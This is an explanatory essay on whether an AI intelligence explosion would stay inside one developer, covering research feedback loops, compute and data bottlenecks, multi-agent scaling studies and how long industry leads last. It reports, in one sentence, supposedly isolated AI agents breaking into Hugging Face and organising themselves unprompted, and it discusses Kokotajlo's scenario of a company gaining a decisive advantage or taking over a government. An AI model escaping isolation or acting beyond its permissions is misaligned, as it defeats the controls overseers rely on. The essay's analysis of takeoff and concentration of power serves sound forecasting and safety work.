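Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast progress could become. They average Ho and Whitfill's results and assume that the first doubling takes four and a half months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

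That is faster than the formula above gives for the same *r*, about 1.4. The average behind that result implies that, at a given level of software, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, since extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 23 months.

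The estimates for AI measure how much computation it takes to *train* a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to *use* the model. Developers can turn more efficient training into a more capable model, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many extra researchers the added ability is equivalent to.

### Experiments need computers

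The historical data have another weakness, which matters more for a developer working alone. While researchers were improving software, their computers were also becoming far more powerful, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on having more computing power.

Researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training small models. According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that a software explosion isn't possible if these tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove this constraint.

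Suppose a developer can run 100 experiments a month, each 1% of the size of its largest training run, and then doubles the efficiency of its software. It can now run 200 experiments of the old size, but the effective size of its largest training run has also doubled. If an experiment must still be 1% of that size to be informative, the developer can again run only 100 a month, shared among twice as many AI researchers.

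Small experiments can sometimes show what would happen at a larger scale. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer gives large gains in big training runs and only fairly small gains in small ones, so a developer that could run only small tests might have overlooked the transformer. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and want more data on how well small experiments predict large ones.

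Plentiful AI labour could make each experiment more useful. Forethought suggests that AI researchers would find bugs before a run began, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as they had their answer. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better harnesses. More speculatively, they might move to a kind of AI that people or other AIs design directly and hardly train at all.

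But fixed hardware could also make good ideas scarcer. Each time computers have become much more powerful, researchers have been able to run experiments at a new scale, and perhaps make some easy discoveries. A developer with the same machines year after year would have no new scales to explore.

If experiments have to keep growing, the developer needs more chips for each round of improvement, and chipmakers become part of the feedback loop. That wouldn't spread the gains very widely, because a rich developer could buy a large share of the world's chips and only a few companies can make the best ones. But the developer would have to wait for factories, and its suppliers would have some control over its pace.

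### Data from outside the company

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet text for training models will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers also use examples written by experts, but people may struggle to write useful ones for AI that is better than they are.

A model can produce some of its own training data when software can check the answers. For example, it can attempt many mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and learn from them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works well in mathematics and coding because checking an answer is easier than finding it.

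Much of AI research fits this pattern, since an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Other subjects don't, such as drug research, where somebody has to give a drug to cells, animals or patients and wait to find out whether it works. According to Transformer, AI will probably need new methods to learn as much from a few examples as people do.

An explosion that ran on checkable tasks might therefore continue without outside data, and need it only to become useful elsewhere. A developer could have AI that was superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research, and still need hospitals, laboratories and customers to make it good at other things. The improvement would be contained at first, but many of the benefits, and perhaps much of the power, would depend on other organisations. Ord similarly writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*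 that even with unlimited software efficiency, today's training methods might not produce skill at work that no algorithm can score.

### Work that people still do

The calculations with *r* assume that AI does all the research. In the hypothetical project used to explain Drexler's bottlenecks, people still did a tenth of the work, which limited the speedup to a factor of ten.

But that limit can rise. Suppose each generation of AI halves the share of the work that needs people, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The maximum speedup then rises from 10 times to 20 to 40. Progress could keep accelerating before automation was complete if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

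Davidson and three co-authors reach a similar conclusion with a model that Chan and colleagues cite. The model covers hardware research as well as software, so it only indirectly supports an explosion in software alone. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

If the developer's own staff do the remaining tasks, those tasks slow the loop down, but it stays inside the company. The company could hire more people to do them or reassign its programmers. The loop would spread beyond the company only if the remaining tasks were ones it couldn't do itself, such as running a chip factory.

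### Waiting for the next model

A better training method makes AI systems that do research more capable only after someone has trained a model with it. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how much the need to train new models would delay an explosion. Developers can keep improving a finished model in other ways, but it is unclear by how much.

Forethought expects training time to delay a software explosion but probably not prevent it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut its next run from two months to about 20 days and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute.

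Ord is more doubtful that this could continue for long. He examines the most extreme kind of growth, which has a *vertical asymptote*, a date by which the curve would pass every finite level. The usual equations produce such a date whenever *r* stays above 1. (Ord's *r* is a slightly different quantity with the same threshold.) Those equations treat improvement as continuous, as though every discovery made the AI researchers better the moment they made it.

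Ord instead follows the loop round by round, and proves that ability can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if two things are true:

- The generation times (the lengths of the rounds) add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many rounds.
- The gains from all the rounds together have no upper limit.

Rounds of 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition, because their total never exceeds two months. Rounds of 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't meet it, because their total grows without limit even though each round is shorter than the last. If every round must take at least, say, a week, there is no such date, however much AI improves in each round.

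A takeoff can still be fast without a vertical asymptote. Suppose the AI researchers in the example with an *r* of 1.9 improve only when a training run finishes, every 100 days. After each of the first five runs, their software is about 2, 5, 17, 115 and 2,600 times as efficient as at the start. It passes a thousandfold gain on day 500, compared with day 344 when improvement is continuous.

It assumes that a single run can deliver an enormous gain. If each run could only double efficiency, the thousandfold gain would take 1,000 days, and progress would stay steady. Ord thinks something like this is plausible. He describes growth that speeds up as AI replaces slow human work, settles at a much faster steady rate once the rounds can't get shorter, and levels off near some limit. He also warns that steady progress can be dangerous if it is fast enough. Research at ten times the human pace would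 fit a decade of progress into each year, even if it never sped up further.

A developer can wait for training by itself, whereas a shortage of chips or data brings others into the loop. The wait also doesn't necessarily help rivals much. In the example with large gains, a rival exactly one run behind would have software 115 times as efficient on day 500 as at the start, but the leader's would be about 23 times as efficient as the rival's. If each run could only double efficiency, the leader's software would never be more than twice as efficient as that rival's.

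### Why the forecasts differ so much

Naam thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale like *r*'s, where 1 is just enough to sustain the loop, today's loop would be between 0.1 and 0.2. All the estimates above are much higher, and even the lowest ends of their ranges are about twice that.

Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology. He divides self-improvement into five types, starting with AI that makes people more productive and ending with a runaway loop. In the types between, AI works more independently, but the returns still diminish. He sees progress on the first two types, which include powerful models training smaller ones, and doubts that the runaway type will happen without a major conceptual breakthrough.

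Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, adds that improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step, even if AI does all the research. But the values of *r* above already include diminishing returns in software research. In the example with the papers, a doubling that took three papers instead of two still led to an explosion. Returns would have to diminish steeply to prevent one. Naam thinks they do, partly because extra agents working in parallel add much less to hard research than most models of an explosion assume.

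Changing that assumption alone can reverse the result. Suppose *r* is 1.4 when doubling the number of AI researchers doubles useful effort. If doubling them raised useful effort by only 41%, *r* would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a similar argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that ignores diminishing returns, but it doesn't rule out an *r* above 1, because ideas get harder to find at every value of *r* in the table. Research budgets also pay for computers, so cost per unit of progress doesn't directly measure how much researchers achieve.

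In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the threshold at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in the number of people, the amount of training compute or other outside inputs. This is close to what a developer would need for an explosion of its own. Chan and colleagues cite the analysis for their view that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. If so, Naam's claim that today's loop is too weak is compatible with Forethought's view of what happens after full automation.

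The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident. Noahpinion reports his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI suddenly improved, because persistence can yield many discoveries in both. He points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. If he is right, past human research may be a poor guide to what AI researchers will find. But a mathematician can check a proof without training a model, so progress in mathematics is little evidence about the limits on experiments.

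Much of the disagreement comes from using the same historical record to answer a question it wasn't designed for. In the earlier example, efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times. Someone who attributes every efficiency doubling to research calculates an *r* of 1.5 and predicts an explosion. Someone who thinks half of them happened only because computers grew calculates 0.75 and predicts a slowdown. Both use the data correctly, but they differ on what caused the doublings. Whitfill has even found evidence for both sides, having worked on the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and on the finding about experiments that could make them irrelevant.

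Whether progress appears to be speeding up also depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have tested these growth models mainly on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI would improve in an intelligence explosion.

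Early measurements might not settle the question either. Suppose one developer has an *r* of 0.9 and another has an *r* of 1.1, and both take 100 days over their first doubling. Their first three doublings would take 325 and 282 days, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. Ten doublings would take 1,449 and 765 days. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out the most extreme growth, because *r* may change later. He wants companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how often their improvements feed into the next round of research.

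## Whether the work of many AI agents adds up

The calculations with *r* assume that more efficient software lets more AI researchers run, and that more AI researchers make faster progress. The second assumption is less certain than the first. If a company runs a million copies of its best model and they all make the same discovery, it makes no more progress than it would have with one copy.

A distributed explosion also requires the agents' outputs to combine. A society of agents with many owners won't improve much if most of what the agents produce goes unused, or if nobody can tell the good results from the bad. Such a society probably has more variety among its agents than a company has among its copies, but the company can put all its copies on one job and give them a shared record.

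How much extra agents help depends on the job. A hundred agents working on unrelated bugs will fix about a hundred times as many as one agent would in the same time. They may also finish a long job sooner if it can be divided into parts. But a hundred agents might not solve a problem that no single agent could solve, however long it worked.

Naam argues that extra agents mostly speed up work and help much less with solving harder problems. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as the tenth root. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest data on larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse, which would be too weak for a runaway loop, though he says he would like more data.

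### Many separate attempts

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same problem, let them work separately and keep the best answer. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, writing a mathematical proof that software can check, and exploiting an old flaw in a web browser. Each agent had 12 hours and a scoring program it could run at any time. All the agents in the main tests were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

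The gains levelled off quickly. Depending on the task, 20 agents got 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents got, and 50 agents got 81% to 100%.

Statistics explains most of this. Suppose agents' scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the scores vary). For large *N*, the best of *N* independent scores is on average about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

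The square root and the logarithm both flatten the curve. The table gives more exact values for an agent that averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10.

| Agents working alone | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 100 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 |

A better model raises the score in every row by as much as its average improves. A hundred copies of a model that averaged 64 would do about as well as ten thousand copies of this one. Real scores don't always follow a bell curve, and Wang and colleagues found that the formula was only a rough guide on tasks where many attempts failed or where scores hit a ceiling.

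### Agents that share what they find

When agents work separately, what the losing agents learned goes unused. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested teams of ten agents that could post and read notes on a shared forum. On one machine-learning task, a team averaged 79 points, while the best of ten agents working alone averaged 69.

Averaged over the 12 tasks, the best of ten teams, which had 100 agents in total, scored 27% higher than the best of 100 agents working separately. The gap was widest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. On the proof-writing task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19.0.

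However, when Wang and colleagues ran one team of 100 agents on each of four tasks, all four teams did worse than teams of 64 and worse than ten separate teams of ten. Copying is a likely reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying like this spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents trying anything else. The evidence is thin, though, because they ran only one to five teams of each large size. A better forum might also have helped the largest teams, whose forum index listed only the newest and unread posts.

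When a manager agent assigned the work and the other agents couldn't communicate with each other, teams did worse on three tasks than the same number of agents working alone. Workers had to wait for the manager, and every finding had to go through it. This counts against the idea that a single agent could coordinate a very large group, at least with a model of this size.

The strongest evidence that agents can solve harder problems by sharing information comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules players must work out by playing. Teams of five finished 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working alone. It took 33 separate agents to match a team of five. On one game, all 64 solo attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the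 time.

Most of the 25 games remained unsolved with or without a team, and the teams' successes came from only four. Park and colleagues also note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now easily do well on these games. So working in a team let a model do something it couldn't do alone, but a better model could later do it without a team.

In a second test, which was closer to real AI research than the games were, four agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They improved on one another's versions, reused parts of failed ones, and got the program down to 1,957 bytes. The smallest version Park and colleagues got from separate agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human version they knew of was 2,461 bytes.

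In both tests, the agents could check whether a change was an improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the agents get no reliable score for a half-finished solution, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Teams did worse than separate agents when each agent had a small computing budget, because reading and writing messages used up some of it.

Other experiments have found smaller benefits or none:

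- In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent on simulated household tasks, even with two to three times the computing power.
- *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises with the number of agents, peaks and then falls. On abstract algebra and formal logic, eight copies of a Llama model were much less accurate than one.
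- *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams beat single agents at programming, but by most on the easy tasks.

According to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), performance takes longer to level off as agents are added when the agents are more varied than when they are identical, although it levels off in both cases. Variety therefore seems to help, which favours a society of different agents over many copies of one model.

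Agents can also pool their work when nobody wants them to. The supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves into teams without being told to, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

### Faster research or better research

So far, the main advantage of larger groups of agents has been speed. Understanding AI describes tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5, in which most of the improvement came from going from one agent to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, similarly advertises that running up to 100 agents in parallel is 4.5 times faster than doing the steps in sequence.

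The most famous result from a large group of agents is OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Around 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on groups of agents, said he had no evidence that it needed that many. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. He gave the group less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model the rest.

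Speed may still be enough for an intelligence explosion. If a group of agents finishes a year's experiments in four months, the company can train a smarter model sooner, even though the agents are no smarter. Brown didn't expect groups of agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out three times faster.

Economists use λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter, to measure the loss from adding people to a job. Doubling the number of workers multiplies useful output by 2^λ, so a λ of 1 means no loss. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so doubling the agents would raise output by 41% to 62%. Ord says human teams lose about as much.

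A loss this large doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion. In the earlier example, cutting the effect of each doubling to 41% took *r* from 1.4 to 0.7, but that assumed the 1.4 didn't already include any such loss. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* compare software progress with the number of human researchers, who also get in one another's way, so they already include some of this loss. If agents lose only as much as people do, the estimates need no further cut.

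The loss does make an explosion slower. If *r* is the value measured from human research, each doubling of software efficiency takes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The table uses an *r* of 1.4 and keeps the assumption that the first doubling takes four and a half months.

| Doubling the AI researchers multiplies the pace by | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
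|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (Chan and colleagues) | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 2 | 0.82 times | 23 months |
| 1.6 (Ord's higher figure) | 0.87 times | 31 months |
| 1.4 (Ord's lower figure) | 0.91 times | 43 months |

All four rows speed up, but a rival has more than twice as long to respond in the last as in the first.

The table also assumes that λ stays the same as the workforce grows, and nobody has tested that with anything like a million agents. If returns are logarithmic, as Naam believes, λ falls towards zero as the group gets larger, and progress stops speeding up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts should account for this by including how quickly people and machines get better at using a lot of research effort at once, as well as how quickly the effort grows. Agents have recently become better at working together. Brown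 says that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI told Scientific American that each paper, with few exceptions, came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

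The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that a strong model can work on many separate problems at once, but weak evidence about whether agents build on one another's work. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each of the 372 groups covers a different problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result.

Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed most of OpenAI's mathematical results. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719, and it has revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which software can check each step of a proof. People have to check the rest by reading them.

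According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results, although Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed them. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until others can run the model.

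Lean can check a proof's logic, but it takes someone who knows the field to see how much of the proof is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier set from GPT-6 Astra used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on those problems for at least a decade.

Confirming a major result can take mathematicians months or years. An AI that produces one every few hours could leave them with a long backlog, and until they have checked it, other researchers won't know which unformalised results they can rely on.

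### From output to use

Software development already has a queue like this. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) doubled and that reviewing them became the bottleneck. If a team that can review 100 changes a week starts receiving 200, 1,000 changes will be waiting after ten weeks. The team can halve the time it spends on each review, but it will miss more mistakes. Or it can let AI do some of the reviewing, although Claude missed most of the bugs in Anthropic's test on old code.

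Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between work and finished products. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At those figures, each unit of coding led to less than half as many releases as before. Some of the extra code may have improved each release, so the true loss could be smaller.

At OpenAI, the gap between AI use and experiments was much wider. By Naam's account, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. The experiments may have been larger or better planned, and researchers can use tokens for many other things. Still, an estimate of the speed of research based on the amount of text the agents produced would be far too high.

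MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues of whether AI agents could turn their work into finished research. The team took the main questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and their own machine to work on each one. The researchers who had written the papers then judged the results.

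The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on either question. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, which were clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues blamed several weaknesses:

- The agents judged badly what was good enough to publish.
- They had trouble abandoning an approach that wasn't working.
- They kept poor track of their time and computing budget.
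- They drifted away from their instructions.
- When a study's design had a flaw, they responded unimaginatively.

More agents with the same weaknesses would produce more rejected papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors knew whose work they were comparing with their own, so they may have been strict. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with that of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the Claude agents that studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Those agents did very well with a score people had supplied, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

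### When models learn from AI output

AI output can also add up by becoming training data for the next model. But in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each one learns from the unfiltered output of the one before. They called this "model collapse".

One cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose 1% of human-written documents mention a certain fact, and a model mentions it equally often. If the next model learns only from 100 documents written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the second model can't learn the fact or pass it on. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer facts. Mistakes also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own.

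A careful developer would use AI output differently. If the original human documents stay in the training data, the rare fact is there in every round. Developers can also discard bad output before training, and the benefit depends on how well they can spot it. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right.

| What happens before training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share wrong |
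|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| A weak check that passes half the wrong answers | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| A strong check that passes one wrong answer in 20 | 60 | 2 | 3% |

With a strong check, the next model learns from better answers than the first model usually gives. Something like this happened when Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correctness and formatting on an arithmetic game. But a check can't supply answers that the model never produces or restore variety that has already been lost.

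*Athanor* (2026) shows how sharing and training can work together. Four AI agents did research on *post-training*, the stage after a model's main training that makes it better at particular tasks. One agent changed how the model generated its practice attempts, and its score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents were using the change within six hours, and two credited the agent that found it.

The agents also combined the models they had trained. From hour 21 onwards, every new best score came from a model that merged several agents' work, or from further training of such a model. Of the 32 versions tested after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. This is the clearest example of AI work accumulating in another model's parameters, but it wasn't an intelligence explosion, because the agents doing the research didn't get any better at it. Nearly 16 hours in, a person also had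 to tell them that only the team's joint submission would count.

### Where checking is cheap

Results have to be reliable for later work to depend on them. Suppose a new method relies on ten earlier results. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is an 82% chance that all ten are right. If each has a 10% chance, that falls to 35%. Producing results faster doesn't help much if most of the work that depends on them fails.

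The cost of checking varies a great deal with the kind of work:

| Output | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A faster program | Run it and time it | Inputs unlike those in the test |
| A formal proof | Lean | Whether the result is new or matters |
| A change to a large program | Automatic tests | Bugs that no test covers, and whether anyone needs the change |
| A new training method | A small training run | Whether it works in a large one |
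| A research question | None | Everything, until somebody has done much of the research |

Work near the top of the table already accumulates. For example, Google used AlphaEvolve's faster kernel directly in training its next models. This kind of work makes up a useful part of AI research, since much of the field involves making programs run faster or raising a score. Work near the bottom accumulates only as fast as people can judge it or somebody can pay for large experiments.

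The boundary between work that software can check and work that needs expert judgement can move. Formalising more of mathematics would let software check proofs that now need expert readers. Better knowledge of when small experiments predict large ones would likewise let software check more training methods. An AI with good research judgement would move the boundary furthest, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked that judgement.

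Checks that need little compute help a society of agents more than they help a single company. Anyone who receives a Lean proof can check it without trusting the agent that wrote it. But if confirming that a training method works takes a very large training run, only an organisation with enough computers can do it, even if everyone has read about the method.

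## Whether a developer's gains stay with that developer

Other developers can build on a reliable result only if they have access to it. Even if one company's AI made all the improvements, the explosion would stay within that company only if no one else could soon match its capabilities. So far, rivals have usually caught up within months. But this record covers only models that companies chose to release or describe, from a period when AI contributed much less to AI research than it would in an explosion.

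### How much a lead is worth

The value of a three-month lead depends on how quickly AI is improving. If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has

2^(L/D)

times the capability of its rival.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
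| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |

If capability here means software efficiency, a leader ahead by a factor of 8 can run eight times as many AI researchers as a rival with the same computers. To match that, the rival would need eight times as many computers, but only a fifth more if the factor were 1.2.

The table assumes the rival stays the same number of months behind while progress speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo once made a similar assumption but later decided it was a mistake.

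### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate the world without any sudden jump in AI. By a "soft takeoff" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate the world.
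2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and an AI project could plausibly have one.
4. The project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that the takeoff lasts.

Nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo thought this was because imitators had decades to copy from an entire economy. An AI company could keep its ideas in one place and would have to protect them for only a few years.

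In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the fourth step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the projects draw most of their ideas from a common pool, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The gap in distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much smaller.

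Much depends on the leader's share of the work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the leader starts three years ahead of its rival and gains 10 ideas a year. It keeps its own discoveries private and gets the rest from public sources that its rival also uses. Then all progress becomes ten times faster and stays at that pace.

| Share of new ideas that the leader discovers and keeps | Lead before the speedup | Lead just after | Lead five years later |
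|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 30% | 3 years | 0.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 0.3 years | 5.3 years |

By Kokotajlo's rule, the leader would need to be three years ahead after a tenfold speedup. A leader with a tenth of the ideas falls far short of that, one with 30% comes fairly close, and one with half exceeds it. Kokotajlo similarly guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research when a takeoff began could probably gain a decisive advantage. That is a very large share for one company, but automated research could raise a company's share quickly if its rivals had much weaker AI or far fewer computers.

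Kokotajlo's rule about how long a lead a project needs is also uncertain. One commenter asked whether a project's ability to dominate would depend on how many ideas ahead it was. Kokotajlo replied that his model was "a bit janky" and that a better one might use ideas.

Another commenter pointed out that spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which might not speed up along with AI research. If stealing a method still took a spy six months, the leader would produce many more ideas in that time than it used to. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

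Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he didn't expect a company to do so. According to the notes in *Soft-hard takeoff*, his reason seems to be that the runners-up would have AI almost as good as the leader's and could use it to resist. This argument is convincing if the leader's AI is 1.2 times as capable as theirs, but much less so if it is 128 times as capable. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government, because it might take one over through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

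### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI tracks which released model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until February 2024. From then until June 2026, first place passed through 17 models, which held it for a median of about seven weeks and never for as long as 100 days.

This count makes companies' leads look shorter than they were, because it includes cases where a company's new model overtook its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and its successor o1 then led for 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Globaia, which displays Epoch's data, instead counts changes of company and finds 12 since March 2023.

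Some of the changes were also tiny, because Epoch counts any increase in the score, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, though either score could easily have been off by several points. The two companies were effectively tied, which is evidence against a large lead in released models.

*Open-weight* models are models whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. For the 2026 figure, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

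The average difference in score was 8 points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch adds that seven months might be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers couldn't have seen.

Newer estimates of the lag for particular skills are mostly around 6 or 7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 finding that open models were about 7 months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos, and an October finding that they were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened since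 July.

Estimates of these gaps can go out of date quickly. In May, Dario Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. That doesn't show Amodei was wrong about cyber. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

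SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, argues that the gap between developers widens and narrows in cycles. One company makes an advance, such as training models to reason, and jumps ahead. Others then work out how it was done and catch up. If that's right, an average over several months can hide a large lead at the start of a cycle. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might make its next advance before anyone had finished copying the last one.

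### How rivals catch up

Publication is the simplest way for a method to spread, and even partial information can be enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Sometimes a rival benefits just from learning that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the computing power that o1 needed, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Some of these companies may have made the same discoveries independently, since they knew what to look for.

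Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move to the leading developers as well as away from them. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders can also read other developers' papers and download their open models. Copying therefore helps every developer keep up with the others, but it doesn't always help the weaker ones more.

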